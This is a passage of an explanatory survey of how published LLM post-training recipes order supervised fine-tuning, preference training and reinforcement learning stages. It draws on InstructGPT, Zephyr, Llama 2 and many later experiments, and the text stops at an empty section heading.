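# How published post-training recipes order supervised, preference and reinforcement stages

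## The kinds of training stage and how one depends on another

Developers build a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Post-training is everything that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions or writes code. It is divided into stages, each of which is one continuous training run with one kind of objective. A stage starts from a checkpoint, the saved weights of a model at a given point in training. A recipe is a developer's account of which stages it ran, on what data and in what order.

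Post-training recipes have changed quickly. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), a talk by a researcher who worked on several open recipes, describes how they went from three stages in 2022 to training many specialist models and merging them back into one in 2026. The talk also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining shrank from 67% to 7%.

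### What a base model lacks

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained, and it continues whatever text it is given. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A list of questions is plausible web text, but it doesn't answer the user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the problem as a mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next token of a web page and doing what a user asks.

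### What each kind of stage optimizes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the data. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ the loss is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that the model in training assigns. The sum covers the answer only; developers mask out the prompt, so that the model does not learn to write users' questions. A token that the model already expects with 50% probability costs 0.69, and one that it expects with 1% probability costs 4.6. SFT therefore pushes hardest where the example differs most from what the model would have written, and it can install behaviour that the base model almost never shows, provided that somebody can supply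 examples. In a variant called rejection sampling, a model supplies them: it writes several answers to each prompt, and developers keep the best by some score.

Good examples are expensive, and for many tasks people can compare two answers more easily than they can write one. A reward model turns such comparisons into a score. Its loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

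where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher one, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Only gaps count, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from the SFT checkpoint, by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single number, and most of their comparisons were between answers from SFT models. Even the scoring thus depended on an earlier stage.

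Reinforcement learning then samples answers from the model and raises the probability of those with high reward. In the standard form the model pays a penalty for drifting from a frozen checkpoint, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the model and its probability under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and because the penalty preserves variety. Korbak, Perez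 and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the penalty, the best possible solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect and the search for answers is exhaustive.

PPO and GRPO are two algorithms for pursuing this objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which limits each update by clipping. Once an answer's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when the batch was sampled, PPO's objective gives no further incentive to move it. The drift penalty, by contrast, limits how far the model moves over the whole stage. PPO also trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward at each token, so that the algorithm reinforces answers that beat the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced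 GRPO, which drops this network and instead samples a group of answers to the same question. It weights each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and one answer in a group of 64 is correct, that answer gets a weight of about +7.9 and the others get about −0.13 each. If half are correct, the weights are +1 and −1. If none are correct, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

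Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the objective above but replaces the reward model with a program that checks an answer against a known solution or an explicit instruction. *Tulu 3* (2024) coined the name. The reward and the algorithm are separate choices, although GRPO and verifiable rewards were later often treated as one package. *Tulu 3* used verifiable rewards with PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a reward model.

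Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same penalized objective without a reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective's exact solution, in which each answer's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison involves two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives

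$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The model learns to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does. Ideally, the reference is the SFT checkpoint that generated both answers. If that checkpoint isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the preferred answers, so even this short route starts with a supervised stage.

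### Why the order can matter

The exact solution of the penalized objective also explains what a stage inherits. It is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

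Suppose that good answers earn a reward 1 higher than bad ones and that β is 0.5. The factor is then $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the previous stage gave good answers a probability of 1%, the ideal outcome is about 7%. If it gave them 20%, the same reward and penalty give about 65%. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Because reinforcement learning reweights the previous stage's answers, an SFT stage that raises good answers from 1% to 20% also raises what reinforcement learning can achieve.

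Under the formula, it makes no difference which of two rewards comes first if training is perfect. When two penalized stages run one after the other and the second takes the first one's result as its reference, the two factors multiply, and the product is the same in either order. Order matters in practice because real recipes depart from this ideal.

SFT is an exception because it does not reweight the model's existing behaviour. After enough SFT, the model reproduces the training examples regardless of what it did before. A long SFT stage therefore tends to erase the effects of earlier reinforcement learning, while reinforcement learning after SFT builds on it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed a contrast between SFT and DPO in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained eleven copies of Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B to lean to different degrees towards one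 US party's survey answers, then trained each copy further. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought every copy back to the middle. DPO on balanced data left each copy close to its earlier leaning.

The other large difference is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers the model has sampled. With 64 samples per question, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, an answer with a probability of 20% is practically certain to appear, one with 1% appears in about 47% of groups, and one with 0.01% appears in fewer than 1%. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) shows the effect of this limit in practice. It saved checkpoints at 21%, 43%, 64%, 86% and 100% of the steps in one SFT run and started a fresh reinforcement learning run from each, in three formulations of the task. Reward stayed at zero throughout in all three formulations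 from the 21% checkpoint, but began to rise in two of them from the 43% checkpoint.

A small amount of SFT can make a later reinforcement stage more effective. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), GRPO without SFT reached 35.00% accuracy. Starting with SFT on eight examples raised accuracy after GRPO to 69.30%, even though the examples contained corrupted reasoning and taught only the form of an answer.

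The starting point matters even when training omits the drift penalty, which much of the code for training reasoning models now switches off, according to Lambert's textbook. The formula no longer applies without the penalty, but the model still has to produce an answer before training can reward it.

Researchers disagree about how far post-training just brings out what the base model already contains. Lambert defends that view in his book, calling it elicitation, but limits it to lighter recipes. That limit seems right, given how much of the total compute now goes into reinforcement learning. Over many updates, a model can reach answers that its starting checkpoint would hardly ever have written, because each step makes the next one more likely.

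### Three questions to ask of a recipe

Recipes with the same list of stages can differ in which checkpoint each stage starts from, which model produced its data, and which model it uses as a reference.

| Kind of stage | Starts from | Answers come from | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Base model or a later checkpoint | People, other models, or an earlier checkpoint | None |
| Reward model | Often the SFT checkpoint | Earlier checkpoints, in pairs or larger sets | None |
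| DPO | SFT checkpoint | Ideally the reference model | SFT checkpoint |
| PPO and GRPO | SFT or a later checkpoint | The model in training | Usually the stage's starting checkpoint; often none with verifiable rewards |

Results also depend on which version of the model generates the training data. *DeepSeekMath* compared two forms of rejection sampling on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One trained on correct answers from the initial SFT model, and the other trained on correct answers from the current model as training progressed, known as on-policy data. The two did about equally well at first, when the models were still nearly identical, but the on-policy form later did clearly better.

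The choice of reference model determines whether repeated stages add up. In the worked example, ideal training against the original reference gives 7% good answers however many times the stage runs. Resetting the reference to the latest checkpoint before each run gives 7%, then 36%, then 80%. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference this way. With these resets, nothing holds the model near its original starting point, so errors in the reward also compound.

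### Continuing or restarting

A developer who has improved a model and wants to improve it again can continue from the last checkpoint, or go back to the base model and train it on better data, some of which the improved model may have written. Continuing keeps the old weights, along with their faults. If the developer restarts from the base model, those weights are discarded, and the new model keeps the earlier improvements only to the extent that the new data reflect them.

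In two experiments on repeated supervised training, restarting from the pretrained model worked better than continuing from an already trained checkpoint. *LLM2LLM* (2024), which enlarges a small dataset over several iterations, gained up to 9% in accuracy by restarting each time, and attributes the weakness of continuing to overfitting on the few original examples. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that a model continued from an SFT checkpoint reached on average 96% of the performance of one started from the base model. It suggests that the base model can learn ways of reasoning without interference from the patterns of earlier training. The gap in the second experiment is small, and neither experiment involved a long reinforcement learning stage, whose results are much harder to capture in a dataset.

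### Scores after each stage are not an order ablation

Most recipes include a table of benchmark scores after each stage. Suppose a model scores 50 after SFT, 56 after DPO and 60 after RLVR. RLVR added 4 points to this particular DPO checkpoint. It might have added 10 if applied directly to the SFT checkpoint, in which case DPO contributed nothing to the final score. DPO might also have added more if it had come last. The scores alone don't show whether either is true. That requires an order ablation, an experiment that changes, removes or swaps a stage while holding the rest fixed.

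A model that scores well after one training stage is not reliably a good starting point for the next. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, put many SFT versions of the same models through the same reinforcement learning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the final score. For a Qwen3 model, more SFT substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* also found no significant correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an exception, using on-policy distillation, which trains a student on its own answers to match a teacher's token probabilities. It started RLVR from several distillation checkpoints,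 and the one with the best score beforehand also finished best, at 43.1% against 38.5–40.8% for later checkpoints.

Liu and colleagues note that a single training sequence mixes a stage's own effect with the effects of earlier stages. To separate the two, they trained the same base models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in each order. They measured how much each path exaggerated an imbalance of opinion in the training data. DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated it least, while GRPO followed by DPO exaggerated it strongly.

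Such designs are rare at scale mainly because they multiply the number of training runs. Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU hours to vary just the SFT and reinforcement learning stages, on models of at most 12 billion parameters.

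## Supervised training first, and how much of it

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with supervised training first, then trained a reward model, then used reinforcement learning. Later developers either kept this order or had to argue against it. Lambert describes it as the widely accepted method around the time ChatGPT came out. Later experiments mostly support starting with some supervised training when the model can't yet do the task. They give much less support to the habit of continuing that stage until the model's scores on it stop rising.

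### InstructGPT step by step

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT stage. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors wrote the others. Training ran for 16 epochs, or passes through the data.

For the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and these overlap so heavily that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together prevented the overfitting.

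PPO then used 31,000 customer prompts with no human answers. The model wrote about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt. The reward model scored each answer, and the drift penalty compared the model at every token with the reference model, which was its supervised starting point.

Ouyang and colleagues noted that the last two steps could be repeated indefinitely, using new comparisons of outputs from the current best model. In practice, only some of their comparisons came from PPO models.

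According to the paper's appendix, the trained models departed from this outline in two ways. The final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, "mostly for historical reasons"; starting from the SFT model gave similar results. PPO started from a separate supervised run of two epochs, with 10% pretraining text mixed in, rather than from the 16-epoch SFT model.

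### Sixteen epochs for one purpose, two for another

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT model for 16 epochs, although its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one, the usual sign of overfitting. They continued because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, and they picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

The measures can diverge because the loss depends on the probability of one specific human answer. Suppose a model lowers the probability of a held-out word from 10% to 1% because it now gives a synonym much more probability. The loss on that token doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, but a reader would notice nothing wrong. If people will use the model without further training, the quality of its answers matters more than the probability it assigns to the human's wording.

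OpenAI was already using two supervised models, one as a finished model that imitates demonstrations and a much more lightly trained one as the starting point for reinforcement learning. For the PPO starting point, Ouyang and colleagues tried supervised runs of one and two epochs, with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining text. Only the 10% mixture stood out, and they judged the results insensitive to the other choices. The range of epochs they tried is too narrow to show how 16 epochs would have affected PPO.

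### Mixing pretraining into the last stage

PPO made the model worse at several standard language tasks. The remedy, called PPO-ptx, adds a pretraining term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. For each small batch, they computed the PPO and pretraining updates one after the other and applied their sum. They used eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, which doubled the training time. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx model.

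The scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in the prompt, show how much the extra term recovered:

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

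PPO started from the two-epoch run, not from the model in the SFT column, so the difference between the SFT and PPO columns reflects both PPO and a different supervised stage.

A stronger drift penalty did not have the same effect. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its default on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model, the losses remained and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, which rarely resemble these tests, whereas the pretraining term covers much more varied text.

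### What InstructGPT compared

In the main evaluation, contractors most preferred the PPO models' answers, followed by those from the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and GPT-3 without one. Adding pretraining updates made little difference to these preferences. In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time.

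The whole sequence beat supervised training alone, but the results don't show that PPO needed a supervised start, because none of these models had gone through PPO without SFT. Other early work gave mixed guidance. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, cites experiments in which starting from human demonstrations worked significantly better than starting from a pretrained model. It also cites a 2022 project that began reinforcement learning from a model with only a dialogue prompt, but cautions that nobody had shown the two starting points to be equivalent.

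### Zephyr without its supervised stage

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the missing kind of test for DPO in *Zephyr*. They trained the base model Mistral 7B in four ways. SFT used about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and DPO used GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers to 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 also judged the results, with a score out of 10 on MT-Bench and a win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval.

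| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The DPO-only model struggled mainly with the format of a conversation. In a published example, it solved a small puzzle correctly but then kept printing the markers that separate speakers. A much shorter SFT stage might have fixed that. Skipping the SFT stage also removed its dialogues from training, so the test can't separate the effect of the order from that of the data.

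The best Zephyr model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. After more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training lowered the score. Tunstall and colleagues present their finding that DPO fails without SFT as a replication of Ouyang and colleagues, although the InstructGPT comparisons include no model given preference training without SFT. SFT followed by DPO became a common open recipe, and a year after Zephyr, *Tulu 3* added RLVR as a third stage.

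### Why reinforcement learning needs some success

DPO's training data already contains good answers, but PPO and GRPO need the model to produce them during sampling. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance that eight samples include at least one correct answer is $1-(1-p)^8$. GRPO also needs at least one wrong answer in the group, because eight equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero.

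| Success rate per answer | At least one of eight correct | Both correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 34% | 34% |
| 30% | 94% | 94% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 34% |

An SFT stage that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 5% makes about 42 times as many groups useful. Raising it from 30% to 60% adds almost no useful groups, and at 95% two thirds of groups are useless again. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) puts the danger threshold for groups of eight at a success rate of 8.3%, below which more than half of all groups contain no correct answer.

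Two models with the same 5% success rate on a benchmark can provide different amounts of signal for reinforcement learning. If a model solves every prompt one time in 20, a third of its groups carry a signal, but if it always solves one prompt in 20 and never solves the rest, none do. Reinforcement learning needs many prompts that the model solves sometimes but not always, and long supervised training can eliminate them.

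### When developers can skip it

The need for SFT is clearest when a task requires a procedure the model doesn't already know. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision model to make valid tool calls, read the results and correct itself. On the visual benchmark CVBench, GRPO without SFT reached 75.3, SFT alone 77.9, and SFT followed by GRPO 83.8. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trained models to detect security flaws in code, GRPO without SFT also did significantly worse than every version that included SFT.

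Pretraining alone can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints, either directly or after SFT. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, direct reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 2% to 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, though some runs from that checkpoint failed to improve. From 10 billion tokens on, direct reinforcement learning matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

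Direct reinforcement learning lagged behind SFT on the harder competition problems of the MATH benchmark. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining closed that gap. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not its gain from reinforcement learning. Skipping SFT therefore means something different for each base model, depending on how much worked mathematics its pretraining data contained. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known model trained without SFT, began from a far larger base model than any of these.

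Other tests skip only an additional round of SFT, because the starting model's developer has already done one. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) began with instruction-tuned Qwen vision models and trained them on medical questions. SFT before reinforcement learning substantially raised scores on questions like those in the training data, but it lowered the average score on unfamiliar ones from 28.9 to 25.1, and the paper's recipe leaves it out.

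*VideoAuto-R1* (2026) found that SFT hurt performance even on its main tests. SFT lowered the starting model's VideoMME benchmark score from 66.0 to 60.1, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it only to 61.7, compared with 66.1 when reinforcement learning was applied directly to the starting model. The paper attributes the loss to low-quality reasoning in the SFT examples, so the result is evidence against using poor data as much as against SFT itself.

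### High scores after SFT can mislead

If some SFT helps and more may hurt, a developer needs a way to tell when to stop. The Llama and Qwen3 results of Kang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) showed that the best score after SFT is an unreliable guide. The team varied the number of SFT examples, the number of epochs, the learning rate and the type of example. They started with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B and the base version of Qwen3 4B. They averaged each result over seven mathematics benchmarks and repeated every reinforcement learning setup at least four times.

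For Mistral, the score after SFT kept rising through four epochs on the same data, but the final score stopped improving after two. Training for eight epochs instead of two took four times the compute and gave a better model after SFT but a visibly worse one after GRPO. On one benchmark, Llama models trained on more varied examples without repetition were 5% behind after SFT but finished 5.94% ahead.

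At equal compute, training for two epochs on half the examples usually gives better results than training for one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues then looked for better predictors. One is the loss on held-out examples. Another is pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, as opposed to pass@1, its accuracy on a single attempt. They measured how well each predictor ranked the SFT versions by their final scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

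| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Type of example | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Type of example | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Ouyang and colleagues set aside held-out loss when choosing their 16-epoch model. Using this loss and setting it aside both make sense. A rising loss is a poor guide to whether people will like the model's current answers, but it shows that the model has become overconfident, which limits what reinforcement learning can still change.

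The predictors were tested in a narrower range of settings than the size of the study suggests. Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of these rankings because its final scores hardly differed between most SFT versions. They also tested only on mathematics and only with GRPO.

### Smaller gains and worse endings

In many other reported experiments, reinforcement learning improves the model less after longer SFT. The final score can still be just as high if SFT has already taught the model what reinforcement learning would have.

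In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave a 1-billion-parameter model between 1 and 32 epochs of SFT on 100,000 mathematics examples, then trained each version with PPO on different problems. Mathematics scores levelled off at about eight epochs. Scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked at two to four epochs and then fell, while the benefit of PPO shrank. That benefit also shrank when they increased the data from 50,000 to 400,000 examples and used each only once, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) found the same shrinking benefit in 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

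In several experiments, more SFT led to a worse final result. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) started reinforcement learning for screen navigation after one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch model began with the lowest reward but learned faster and ended highest. *SignalReasoner* (2026), on mathematical problems in wireless communication, got noticeably worse accuracy from the last SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one, which it used in all its main runs. In *From SFT to RL*, the gain from GRPO shrank with each increase in SFT and finally turned negative. In the same study, DPO-style preference training kept improving with stronger SFT, unlike in Zephyr.

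The usual explanation is that entropy collapses. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and at zero the model always writes the same thing. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 2 and 32 epochs of supervised training on a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on mathematics was almost the same, at 15.2% and 15.8%, but entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024, and reinforcement learning then improved the 32-epoch model less. Its weights also moved less during this stage, even though the computed updates were larger. Averaging its weights with those of the base model and resetting selected neurons restored much of the lost improvement.

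Aphale and Liu tested how the amount of SFT affects later GRPO on code. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, then gave each version 400 steps of GRPO. More SFT raised accuracy before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%, but lowered the best pass@10 during GRPO from 0.806 to 0.481. In one 5.8-epoch run, accuracy dropped to 2% by step 200. At that accuracy, about 85% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. Adding a drift penalty did not fix this.

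Those headline figures overstate the damage because they come from the best point in each run, estimated with 20 samples per problem. With 128 samples, pass@10 after GRPO was 0.597 for the shortest SFT and 0.553 for the longest, and GRPO lowered pass@10 at every SFT length. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B showed no harm from the same training. Its initial success rate was at least 35%, far above the danger threshold.

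This experiment also shows that pass@64 can be a poor guide to results after GRPO. The Qwen checkpoints all scored between 0.897 and 0.932 on it before GRPO, but their later results differed. All of them could solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, but the over-trained ones started GRPO with less variety in their outputs.

These findings don't give a recommended number of epochs, because the datasets differ in size. Two epochs on InstructGPT's demonstrations amount to about 26,000 examples, while one epoch in *EvoLM* is 100,000. *SPEAR* (2026) instead varied the share of data used for SFT, and got its best results on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 30% for SFT and the rest for reinforcement learning. But every example moved into SFT was taken from reinforcement learning, so the decline beyond 30% may partly reflect a shortage of reinforcement learning problems. All these experiments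 run SFT first; others have tested it after reinforcement learning. Meta also warned in its Llama 4 report, as Kang and colleagues note, that too much SFT may constrain the stage that follows.

### The examples matter as much as the amount

Kang and colleagues found that training on the shortest worked solutions raised scores fastest during SFT. These solutions resembled what the model already wrote and were easy to learn, but they led to significantly lower scores after GRPO than randomly chosen solutions did. For Qwen3, only two of the datasets compared gave better results than skipping SFT: the longest solutions and an equal mixture of the longest and shortest.

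Training on varied solutions to each problem also helps. Bansal and colleagues used one solution per problem in their main SFT runs. When they used all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each problem, SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, ahead of direct reinforcement learning.

Supervised training on a model's own answers can still reduce the variety of its outputs. *POPE* (2026) built SFT examples for hard problems by joining the opening of an expert solution to the model's own correct continuation. Entropy still collapsed, and the model solved fewer of the hard problems during reinforcement learning than with *POPE*'s alternative, which supplies the expert guidance during reinforcement learning.

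Demonstrations also set habits that reinforcement learning tends to keep. *ASTER* (2026) divided 45,000 examples of mathematical problem-solving by how often they used a tool, ran SFT on each subset, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each resulting model. The subset with at least nine tool calls per example gave the best results on a competition test, ahead of the full dataset. The subset with at most one call per example came last, because it taught the model to use the tool only for quick checks, if at all, and reinforcement learning did not undo the habit.

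## Repeating the stages in rounds: Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta made repetition central to its recipes for Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024, whereas OpenAI had only partly repeated InstructGPT's reward-model and PPO stages. A round is one pass through a set of stages that the developer repeats with fresh data. In both Meta recipes, the chat model from one round generated many of the answers used to train the next round's model.

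### A short supervised stage

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) began SFT with public instruction data. They then set aside millions of third-party examples and used a much smaller set written by paid annotators, and their results improved notably. They stopped collecting at 27,540 annotations and trained for two epochs.

Touvron and colleagues inspected 180 examples and found that samples from the SFT model were by then often as good as the human answers. Thomas Scialom, who led the post-training work, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that the first plan had been to buy about 100,000 more written answers. Meta moved its annotation budget to comparisons instead. Scialom's reason was that comparisons can take a model beyond its annotators' writing ability, since an annotator might be able to judge a haiku but not write one.

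### Why the reward model needs new comparisons

The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons, for a total of 1,418,091. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models on these choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict.

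Touvron and colleagues worked in rounds, gathering comparisons of the latest model's answers before training the next version, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. Every improvement to the chat model changes its answers. For example, if an early model often replies in one curt sentence and annotators prefer fuller replies, a reward model can get most of these comparisons right by scoring longer replies higher. Once the chat model always writes several paragraphs, length is little guide to quality, and further training against the old reward model mainly produces longer answers.

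They don't report how fast the accuracy falls. Anthropic, which had described the same procedure a year earlier in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), provides better evidence for the value of fresh comparisons. It trained two 52-billion-parameter models with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of answers from early models. The other used the same number, split evenly among early models, models with rejection sampling, and models from earlier rounds of reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data. Since the datasets were the same size, the newer comparisons must have been worth more than the old ones they replaced.

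The same work shows that answers get harder to compare as models improve. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons from early models, 70% from rejection sampling and 67% from later rounds. That reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so the decline came from better answers being harder to tell apart, not from drift. Llama 2's annotators had the same difficulty, and the share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose steeply over the batches. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of pairs with a significant difference, but in only 54.7% of these near-ties. A reward model may therefore need more comparisons in a later round to learn as much as it did in an earlier one.

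### Rejection sampling first, then PPO

As the batches came in, Touvron and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Through V4 they used only rejection sampling, in which the best available reward model scored answers from the latest model. After V4 they added PPO, which started from the version's rejection-sampling checkpoint. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, summarize every Llama 2 round as rejection sampling followed by PPO, but most versions had no PPO.

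Touvron and colleagues say that rejection sampling and PPO differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling is broad because it tries many answers to the same prompt, while their PPO tried one. PPO is deep because the model changes between batches of answers, so each batch reflects earlier training, whereas in rejection sampling one frozen model generates the whole dataset.

PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations with 512 answers in each, so the model that wrote the last batch had already been updated hundreds of times. Four versions trained with rejection sampling amount to four such updates. Touvron and colleagues note that repeating rejection sampling over several versions makes the two methods more alike. Each PPO iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so a run took between 18 and 37 hours.

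Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated answers for rejection sampling. The smaller models trained on the selected answers, so in this stage they learned to imitate a stronger model.

Touvron and colleagues also found that they had to readjust the sampling temperature between rounds as the model changed. A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. After reinforcement learning, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was between 1.2 and 1.3. Anthropic's researchers also worried about their models' answers becoming less varied, and they collected comparisons from several snapshots of their models at once, partly to counter this.

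### Where each version started

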